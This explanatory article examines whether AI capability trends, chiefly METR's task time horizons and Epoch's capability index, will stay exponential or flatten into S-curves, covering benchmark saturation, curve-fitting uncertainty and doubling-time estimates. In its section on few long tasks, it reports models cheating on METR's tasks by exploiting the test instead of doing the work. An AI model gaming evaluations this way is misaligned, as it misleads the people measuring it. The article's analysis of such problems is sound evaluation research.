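# Will exponential trends in AI capability continue or flatten?

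## The claim, and how AI capability is measured

Several measures of artificial intelligence (AI) capability have grown roughly exponentially in recent years, multiplying by about the same factor in each equal stretch of time. The best known tracks the length of programming task that a system can complete. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) traces this length from about two seconds for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which OpenAI's rival Anthropic released in February 2026. AI systems will take on projects that occupy skilled people for months if this kind of growth lasts a few more years, but will remain tools for shorter work if it levels off. The Indian Express reported that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of sustaining the growth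 in task length.

People who argue about whether the growth will "flatten" often have different things in mind, and they often read their answers off different instruments.

### Two curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. If AI systems can handle one-hour tasks today and that length has a doubling time of four months, they will handle 8-hour tasks in one year, 64-hour tasks in two years and 512-hour tasks in three years. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up multiplies the value by the same number, exponential growth is a straight line.

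A logistic curve, or S-curve, grows almost exponentially at first and then slows as it nears a ceiling. Its growth rate is r · y · (1 − y/K), where y is the present size, K is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. While y is tiny compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1, so growth is nearly exponential. As y approaches K, that term approaches 0, and so does the growth rate. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where y is half of K.

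An exponential curve that starts at 1 and doubles every period reaches 8 after three periods. A logistic curve with the same starting value and initial growth rate, but a ceiling of 100, reaches 7.5, and most AI measurements are far too noisy to detect the difference. After five periods the exponential is at 32 and the logistic curve is at 24. After seven, just past the logistic curve's inflection point, they are at 128 and 56, and after ten they are at 1,024 and 91.

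### Scores out of a hundred

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers test AI models, and the result is usually a percentage. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers subjects from genetics to international law, and random guessing scores 25%. Lee reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% by 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

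Those numbers nearly stopped rising in 2023 because the benchmark was saturated, not because AI progress had nearly stopped. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so high that it no longer separates them, and any benchmark scored as a percentage must eventually saturate if models keep improving. Percentages also make gains near the top look small. A model that goes from 90% to 95% has halved its errors, but its score has risen only five points.

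### The time horizon

In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced a measure called the time horizon, which has no maximum. It is the length of task an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates it.

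METR assembles over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a success criterion that a program can check. It hires professionals to do most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length; for the rest it relies on estimates. An AI agent, meaning a model equipped with tools and allowed to act over many steps, then attempts each task six times. Finally METR fits a curve for that agent:

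probability of success = σ(β · [log h − log t])

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The fitted logistic curve describes how one model's success rate varies with task length, so its shape is not evidence that growth in capability will level off over the years.

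A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The agent's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are based on someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who needs longer than a colleague who knows the code. The tasks are also well defined. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a job that calls for judgment, its staff considered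 none of the results useful.

Time horizons have no maximum, but measuring them requires tasks hard enough for models to fail. The hardest tasks in the suite that METR used in early 2026 took people about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of them. As Lee points out, it failed too few tasks to fix an upper limit, so its estimated time horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR has since marked estimates above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable. Saturation therefore makes time horizon estimates imprecise, whereas it makes percentage scores flatten. Longer tasks are the remedy, and METR added some in November 2026, but they are expensive. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one human attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000.

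The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimated level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

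### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI takes another route around saturation. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score per model. The method comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models for inferring a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as a student's ability, from answers to test questions. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Epoch AI treats whole benchmarks as the questions and fits this formula:

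performance of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b · [C_m − D_b])

C is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI score, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α reflects how widely the benchmark's problems vary in difficulty. The scale relies on overlap, meaning that the same models take different benchmarks. The GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. Since the same model took both, the gap has to come from the tests. With enough overlaps like this, the fit can place a model from 2023 and a model from 2025 on one scale even if they have no useful test in common.

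The units are arbitrary, like degrees on a thermometer, and only differences between scores are meaningful. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, but this doesn't make GPT-5 "15% better". If capability rises in equal steps past a benchmark's difficulty, so that α(C − D) goes from −3 to 3 one unit at a time, the expected scores are 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Steady progress in capability therefore produces an S-curve on the test, which looks like a take-off at the start and a plateau at the end.

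### The same progress on different scales

Data from three OpenAI models illustrate the point. The ECI values and test scores below come from Epoch AI, and the time horizons come from Lee. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems. The FrontierMath score for o1 comes from a higher reasoning setting than its other figures.

| Measure | GPT-4 (March 2023) | o1 (December 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
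|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92% | – | – |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 1% | 73% | 87% |
| FrontierMath | – | 9% | 25% |
| ECI | 125.7 | 140.8 | 150.0 |
| 50% time horizon | 4 minutes | 40 minutes | 3 hours |

GSM8K scores had almost no room to rise after early 2023. Since then, scores on OTIS Mock AIME rose sharply and then more slowly, while scores on FrontierMath have barely begun to climb. Over the same period, the time horizon grew 45-fold and the ECI rose by 24 points.

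The measures in the last two rows are closely related. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon doubled a little over three times while the ECI gained 15 points. From o1 to GPT-5, it doubled a little over twice while the ECI gained 9, so each doubling corresponded to between four and five ECI points. Three rounded data points prove little, but there is reason to expect this pattern because the two formulas have the same form, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. If the underlying quantity rises steadily, the ECI therefore rises linearly and the horizon in hours rises exponentially.

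The claim that AI is improving exponentially is therefore partly a claim about the unit of measurement. The statistician William Fithian (2026) checked whether a tenfold increase in task length is always an equally large step in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to the assumed line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model would have seemed to improve unusually fast while it crossed the flat range.

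### Three meanings of "flatten"

In its mildest sense, "flatten" can mean saturation, when a test score nears its maximum. This happens to every successful benchmark, and it is not evidence that ability has kept growing or that it has stopped.

The more serious claim, and the one most people mean, is that the models themselves are improving more slowly. In that case, the time horizon would take longer to double, the ECI would gain fewer points a year, and scores would rise slowly even on tests with plenty of room left. Progress can slow in this way without reaching a ceiling. If the doubling time lengthened from four months to twelve and stayed there, growth would still be exponential, but a forecast made at the old rate would be far too high within two years.

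Finally, in stalled output, ability keeps growing but the amount of useful work does not keep pace. Real work often lacks a clear criterion of success, depends on other people, and has to be checked before anyone can use it. The human time and cost of checking, called the verification burden, can offset much of what a more capable model saves. Evidence on output has to come from workplaces. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on the company's own researchers, estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

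None of the three implies another. MMLU saturated while time horizons kept doubling. A modest gain in ability could raise output sharply if it made a system reliable enough to run with less checking.

### Where the measures and the debate stand

The figures below have different dates because no model has recent results on all four measures. Newer models have scored higher than GPT-5 on the ECI.

| Measure | Reading | What a plateau would mean |
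|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90.2% (GPT-4.1, 2025), usable maximum about 93% | Saturation |
| 50% time horizon | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | Slowing ability, if the tasks are long enough |
| ECI | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | Slowing ability |
| Two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI | 46% completed by agents (October 2026) | Stalled output, or slowing ability |

The working assumption behind METR's chart is that the trend will continue. METR fits an exponential to its data and reports no evidence that growth in the time horizon is slowing. This describes the record so far, and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told The New York Times (in an article republished by The Indian Express) that she was not sure how long the trend would continue.

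The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trend is bending upwards. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that progress there was roughly twice as fast as before. He writes that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, may be less than a year away. Much of METR's estimate is based on an index of tasks that are easy to verify, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself warned the index could exaggerate the real improvement.

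On the side of flattening, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks that agents handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He also argues that the gap is widening. These are claims about output, and they are compatible with continued growth at a much lower rate. A forecast that ability itself will soon slow needs a different argument, for instance that part of the recent speed of progress came from a one-time shift of computing power into reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. That shift cannot be repeated once reinforcement learning already takes a large share of computing power.

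Others think the data cannot settle the question. Lee says it is unknown whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact, because the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is so uncertain. In *Against the METR graph*, the researcher Nathan Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, because the tasks are artificial and the human times come from a small, unrepresentative group of people. His objection to the tasks is strong against reading the time horizon as a forecast about jobs, but weaker against the narrower claim that models are getting better at programming work that can be checked, which is what METR set out to measure.

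## What early data can say about where a curve will end

Even if everyone agreed on the tasks and the human times, they would still face the harder problem of predicting where the curve will bend. A logistic curve looks like an exponential early on, so measurements taken before the bend give little information about where it will come.

### The size of the gap

Let L be the present value of a logistic curve with ceiling K, and let E be the value it would have reached if its original exponential growth had continued. Then

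(E − L) / E = L / K

The percentage by which the curve falls below the exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. At 1% of its ceiling, it is 1% below the exponential, and at 10%, it is 10% below.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour time horizon, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If the ceiling were 120 hours, an exponential with no ceiling would have reached 13 hours and 20 minutes at the same point. If the ceiling were only 24 hours, the model would already be at the inflection point, and the exponential would have reached 24 hours. Both values are inside the confidence interval.

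A series of models makes a better test than a single model, because the growth rate across the series is more reliable than any one model's level. But the growth rate changes slowly too. At 10% of the ceiling, a doubling time that began at 4 months has lengthened by 11%, to 4.4 months. That change is smaller than the margin of error on METR's first estimate of the doubling time, which was 212 days, plus or minus 40 days (19%), according to Toby Ord of Oxford University in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025).

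| Share of the ceiling reached | Doubling time at that moment | Time left to the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 months | 27 months |
| 5% | 4.2 months | 17 months |
| 10% | 4.4 months | 13 months |
| 25% | 5.3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 8.0 months | 0 |

The last column follows from the ratio L/(K − L), which is the level reached divided by the distance left to the ceiling. This ratio grows exponentially at the original rate along the whole curve. It rises ninefold, from 1/9 at 10% of the ceiling to 1 at the halfway point, which takes log₂(9), or about 3.2, of the original doubling times. That is 13 months if the doubling time is 4 months, and about 20 months if it is the 196 days that METR (2026) found for the whole period since 2019. A curve can therefore be just over a year from its halfway point while its slowdown is still too small to see.

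### Fitting the ceiling

In principle, three exact readings are enough to determine the ceiling of a logistic curve, because the curve has only three unknowns (its growth rate, its ceiling and its starting value). Take a curve that starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 100. After two doubling times it is at 3.88, and after four it is at 13.91. The ceiling of 100 can be calculated from those three values. But if the last reading is 5% too low, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 60, and if it is 5% too high, 258. If it is 10% too high, the calculation gives no ceiling, because the readings then grow faster than an exponential.

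Biologists who fit growth models have found that early data can leave a curve's ceiling very uncertain. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling of a logistic curve when it is inferred from the early and middle part of the curve. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) concludes that the maximum is "non-identifiable" from early data alone, meaning that many different values fit equally well.

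All this assumes that the curve is logistic, meaning that its percentage growth rate falls linearly as the level rises. Without that assumption, the ceiling is even harder to estimate from early data. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, construct S-shaped curves that grow exponentially, without slowing, until they are halfway to their ceiling. A curve with a ceiling of 1 and a curve with a ceiling of 5 are then the same exponential up to 0.5, and even infinitely many error-free readings below that level could not distinguish them.

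The first people to buy a new product are often unlike those who buy it later, so early sales may contain no information about how the later group will respond. AI progress may also be limited by factors that don't affect the early data. If a shortage of chips or training data starts to slow progress in 2028, the time horizons measured from 2019 to 2026 will contain no sign of it.

Forecasters who fit S-curves tend to put the inflection point too close to the date of the forecast. Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as cases accumulated, and the estimated inflection point kept moving with the forecast date until the true inflection point arrived. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-curves to METR's data and projects an inflection point in the near future. That projection may be right, but the simulation is a reason for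 caution about it.

### An epidemic with a known mechanism

Epidemiologists faced the same difficulty in spring 2020, though they understood what drove their curve far better than anyone understands what drives AI progress. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares et al., 2020) models the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. Its model moves people between groups (susceptible, confined, infected, and recovered or dead). The paper fits this model to daily case counts up to 29 March, 18 days after schools closed.

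By then the curve was visibly bending, yet the fit gave only a 26% chance that the lockdown would bring the epidemic to a peak. In the other 74% of cases, the lockdown slowed the spread without stopping it. The epidemic peaked around 18 April. This doesn't show that the 26% estimate was wrong, because the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, which may have changed the outcome.

The bend was ambiguous because even a lockdown too weak to stop an epidemic bends the curve. To see how much of the uncertainty came from bad data, Castro and colleagues simulated an epidemic with no noise or gaps in the data, using typical parameter values from the Spanish fit. With those values, the lockdown lengthens the doubling time from under two days to about a month, but cases keep growing exponentially. The model still produced a wide range of possible futures from the growing phase of these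 perfect data, and it gave a 3% chance that the epidemic was under control, though it was not.

A period of slower AI progress, if one comes, could likewise be a transition from one exponential to another with a longer doubling time. The epidemic is easier to forecast in one respect, because a disease cannot infect more people than there are, while nobody has established a comparable maximum for the length of task that an AI system can complete.

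### The choice of scale

Whether a curve appears to bend depends partly on the scale used to plot it. Suppose the time horizon, L, follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of K. Plotted in hours, the curve steepens until the horizon reaches half its ceiling, then flattens. Plotted as the logarithm of hours, it flattens from the start, because the percentage growth rate is always falling. Plotted as the logarithm of L/(K − L), it is a straight line. The models rank in the same order on all three scales, but the curve has an inflection point only on the first.

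Choosing a unit is easy for infections, because we can count them, but capability has no natural unit. If one translator makes half as many mistakes as another, she is better, but nobody can say how many units of translating ability separate them. Similarly, tests of AI models are fairly good at showing which of two models is better but poor at showing by how much.

An hour is a real unit of time, but treating an hour of human work as a unit of ability leads to strange conclusions. The estimated time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If minutes measured ability, that one upgrade would have added more ability than all previous progress in AI.

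Part of the exponential trend may come from measuring tasks by how long they take people. Psychologists commonly model the time people need to solve a problem as growing exponentially with its difficulty. If that holds for programming tasks, steady gains in ability are enough to produce the exponential, and METR's logarithmic chart, where the trend is a straight line, is the more natural way to show it.

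The argument for measuring AI progress in hours is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so the length of a task is probably closer to its economic value than a test score is. This is a fair reason to track the time horizon, but it supports a claim about usefulness rather than ability. Forecasts are easier to check when they avoid the word "capability" and instead predict, for example, that the time horizon on a given set of tasks will pass 160 hours by a given date. Anyone can check whether that happened, whatever scale they prefer.

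### How small gains lengthen tasks

A change of scale can also remove a ceiling. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the length of task that a given accuracy makes possible has no such limit. Suppose a task consists of n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and a single mistake ruins the whole. The chance of success is then pⁿ, and the length that a model completes half the time is

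H = ln 0.5 / ln p

This gives about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. When accuracy is close to 100%, halving the error rate doubles the length. A model that improves from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75% appears to make little progress on a test of single steps, but the length of the tasks it can finish grows from 69 steps to 138 and then 277.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that shrinking gains on short tests don't make larger models a poor investment. Exponential growth in task length implies ever smaller improvements in step accuracy.

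The formula also shows how growth could stop. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps, and a tenth of those errors (0.1% of steps) have a cause that further progress will not remove. The rest halve every four months. Task length then very nearly follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 693 steps. The model is now at 69 steps, a tenth of the ceiling. It will reach half the ceiling after 3.2 halvings, when the avoidable errors have become as rare as the permanent ones. To foresee this today, an observer would have to notice that one error in ten is permanent, which might be possible from studying the errors themselves but not from task lengths alone.

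To test how long models can keep going, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and told them to answer without reasoning first.

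All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns, whereas a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models lasted clearly longer than smaller ones, although the small ones already had all the knowledge the task required. The gains did not appear to diminish with size, but the researchers chose not to derive a scaling law (a fitted formula for how performance changes with size) because they had at most four sizes per model family.

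"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" also reports how many additions leading models of 2025 could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Large models that answered without reasoning could not get past six. If errors were constant and independent, these results would imply that GPT-5 made an error on about 0.01% of steps and Claude 4 Sonnet on about 0.05%. A difference of 0.04 percentage points would be too small to notice on most benchmarks, but here it would be enough for GPT-5 to do five times as many additions.

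Adding up numbers is very different from running a software project, and Sinha and colleagues call improvement on their task necessary but not sufficient for completing long real-world tasks. They also give no credit when a model corrects an earlier mistake.

### The half-life of an AI agent

Ord applied similar reasoning to METR's data, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. In his model an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% time horizon h is the half-life:

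probability of success = 2^(−t/h)

Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-day tasks succeeds a quarter of the time on two-day tasks. The 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which is close to the predicted third given the noise. A 50% horizon of 12 hours would correspond to a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes.

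On this account, all the time horizons depend on a single failure rate and double whenever it halves. They would flatten if the rate stopped falling, so whether there is a ceiling depends on whether some failures are permanent. Ord claimed only that a failure rate that stays constant throughout a task was roughly right for METR's tasks, and he noted that it doesn't fit people. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant rate predicts less than 1%. People may be better at repairing their mistakes, or the average may mix stronger and weaker workers.

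### Are errors constant and independent?

In the running-total experiment, the models that answered directly became less accurate as the turns went by. Sinha and colleagues found that seeing their own earlier mistakes led these models to make more. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, accuracy at the hundredth turn fell, and it fell further the more wrong answers they planted. Models with more than 200 billion parameters still had this weakness. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. So this experiment gives no reason to expect earlier errors to cause later ones in reasoning models, which now dominate.

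METR's data give very different estimates of how long a task AI agents can complete with 99% reliability, depending on the type of curve fitted to them. The half-life model assumes that an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. The Weibull distribution, a standard extension of that model, adds a number k for how the rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant rate because fits to METR's data put k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a 99% horizon of less than 40 seconds, compared with 10 minutes under a constant rate. METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long,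 so Ord called these horizons "deeply uncertain".

A mix of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate seem to decline with task length, as Ord had mentioned in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate per minute, but the rate is higher for some tasks than for others. Agents almost always fail the hard tasks among the longer ones, so nearly all the successes there come from easy tasks. The average failure rate then seems to decline with length, even though it is constant within each task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) simulated agents with constant failure rates on such a mix, and the Weibull fit gave k = 0.53, close to the value that had convinced Ord. Zhao also proved that a success curve with this apparent decline is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

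Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether a model's failure rate changes over the course of a task. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the rate rises, succeeding twice at the shorter task is more likely. When Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs, no model showed a falling rate. In the older of two data releases, the rate appeared to rise for all five leading models. In the newer release, the result depended on the source of the human completion times. When the test used only tasks that METR had timed people on, none of ten leading models showed a clear rise.

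The finding is tentative because it comes from a single-author preprint in which AI assistants did much of the mathematics, and because it depends on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. One is that longer tasks are not also harder per minute. If they are, k can exceed 1 even if no agent gets worse as it works or is hampered by its earlier mistakes. Resolving this would take experiments that stop the same task at several points.

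The value of k determines how strongly small gains compound. Halving the failure rate at every moment multiplies the time horizon by 2^(1/k), which is a doubling if k is 1 and a little more than a tripling if k is 0.6. At Zhao's median estimate for leading models in the newer release, roughly k = 1.9, the horizon grows by only 43%. The general argument of Sinha and colleagues holds in every case, since fewer errors always mean longer tasks, but exponential growth in task length would require much faster cuts in errors at the high end of this range than at the low end.

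### From a ceiling to a date

People who expect AI progress to flatten sometimes argue that every exponential ends. For anything that uses up physical resources this is true, but it only asserts that K is finite. The date depends on how large K is. On a logistic curve, the time left until the inflection point is

original doubling time × log₂(K/L − 1)

With the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 and a doubling time of 4 months, the inflection point comes after 13 months if the ceiling is 120 hours, or three working weeks. It comes after two and a half years if the ceiling is 2,000 hours, about a working year, and after a little over four years if it is 80,000 hours, a 40-year career. These are illustrations, and a new method that starts another S-curve would postpone all of these inflection points.

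The opposite argument, that growth will continue because the data look exponential, supports only a weaker conclusion, because such data cannot show that a ceiling is far away. If measurements were good enough to show that the horizon is less than 25% below its original exponential, a logistic ceiling would have to be more than four times the present level, and the inflection point at least six months away. If growth could instead brake abruptly, in the way Sandberg and colleagues describe, the measurements would not establish even those limits.

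Because the formula uses the logarithm of the ceiling, even a rough estimate of the ceiling is useful. The career-length ceiling is nearly 700 times the three-week one, yet it delays the inflection point by only about three years. An estimate that was wrong by a factor of ten would shift the predicted date of the inflection point by little more than a year. But the ceiling can't be estimated from the early part of the curve, so the estimate has to come from what drives the growth, such as computing power, training data and research.

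## Statistical studies of the time-horizon trend

Early measurements can show that a slowdown has already begun, but not where a distant ceiling lies. METR has reported no slowdown in its time horizons, and it estimates faster growth for recent years than it did at first. Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argue that an S-curve fits the same data and that its inflection point has already passed. They and METR disagree about whether growth in ability itself is slowing, which is difficult to settle because there are too few hard tasks.

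### From horizons to a doubling time

Once METR has estimated a horizon for each model, it takes the frontier models, the most capable of their time, and draws the best straight line through the logarithms of their horizons:

log h = a + b · (release date)

If a line fitted to the natural logarithm of the time horizon has a slope of b per year, the doubling time is 0.693/b years. In March 2025, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR published a doubling time of 212 days, which corresponds to a slope of 1.19. Their 170 tasks ranged from small steps of software work to machine learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours. Their line accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons, and linear and hyperbolic curves fitted substantially worse. Kwa and colleagues predicted that within five years AI systems would automate many software tasks that take people a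 month.

The date in that forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. Going from the one-hour horizon of early 2025 to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings. These would take a little over four years at seven months per doubling, or two and a half years at four months.

The 98% is weak evidence about whether the trend has bent recently. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and the best model of late 2025, the horizon doubled about twelve times, so a line that captures the overall rise will score close to 100% even if the last model or two have only half the horizon it predicts. The fit also ignores the uncertainty in each horizon, which is much larger for recent models than for older ones.

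However, METR's method does not assume exponential growth. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed the data, point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates. The horizons could therefore have followed any curve over time, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that they followed something close to an exponential.

### How the estimate has changed

Progress seemed to speed up during 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 fell well short of that, but he still estimated that the doubling time had dropped to about 135 days, making progress roughly 50% faster than its historical rate.

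In January 2026, METR revised its suite as Time Horizon 1.1, raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. A larger revision followed on 20 November 2026, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, it adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and open-ended tasks that call for judgment, on which models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

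| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | Since 2019 | 212 days |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | About 185 days |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 | About 135 days |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| METR, November 2026, according to Faisal | Recent models | About 110 days |

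The doubling times in the last two rows, 89 and 110 days, come from different tasks, so the difference between them is not good evidence of a slowdown. A change of tasks can move the estimate by more than that. When METR changed its tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, its time-horizon estimate for the November 2023 GPT-4 fell from 9 minutes to 4, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three and a half hours. Between those two models, released 21 months apart, the doubling time is 5.3 months on the old tasks and 3.7 on the new ones. This pair is an extreme case, since the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 barely moved, from 212 days to 196.

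ErnestScribbler found that doubling times are robust to errors in the human timings, but identified one bias that METR's public data cannot rule out. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, the recorded times for the longest tasks are shorter than an average professional would need, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

### Few long tasks and wide intervals

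METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the first chart took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but models soon caught up with those too. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR employee in March 2026, counts 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and ten only sometimes, and it never solved the other five. Any upper limit on its horizon therefore rested largely on the 15 tasks it did not solve reliably.

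The resulting interval of 5 to 66 hours is too wide to show a moderate slowdown in a single model. Suppose the doubling time suddenly lengthened from four months to eight. After a year, the horizon would have doubled one and a half times instead of three, making it 2.8 times lower than on the old trend. The bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 2.4 times lower than its central estimate of 12 hours. METR first estimated 14.5 hours, before it corrected its modelling in March 2026. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, has warned readers to take the noise in these estimates seriously.

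Greater precision requires new tasks, because running the same tasks more often would not add much. If repeated attempts were independent, a system's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happens in 83% of cases. A sixth attempt at a task usually has the same result as the first five.

Cheating, in which a model earns a passing score by exploiting the test instead of doing the work, is a further problem. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The two estimates are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. METR considered neither a robust measurement. Fitting a trend to many models averages out random noise, but it would not average out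 the effect of cheating if cheating became more common with each generation.

### A sigmoid that bends in June 2025

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani made the most direct case for flattening from METR's own data. Their preprint of February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, uses the 15 frontier models on METR's original chart, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also considered a sigmoid (another name for the logistic curve) and concluded that its inflection point would be far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted

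h = γ · σ(δ₁ · date + δ₂)

where γ is the ceiling and the two δs set the speed and position of the rise. They chose the values that made the average squared error in h as small as possible. The inflection point came out at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

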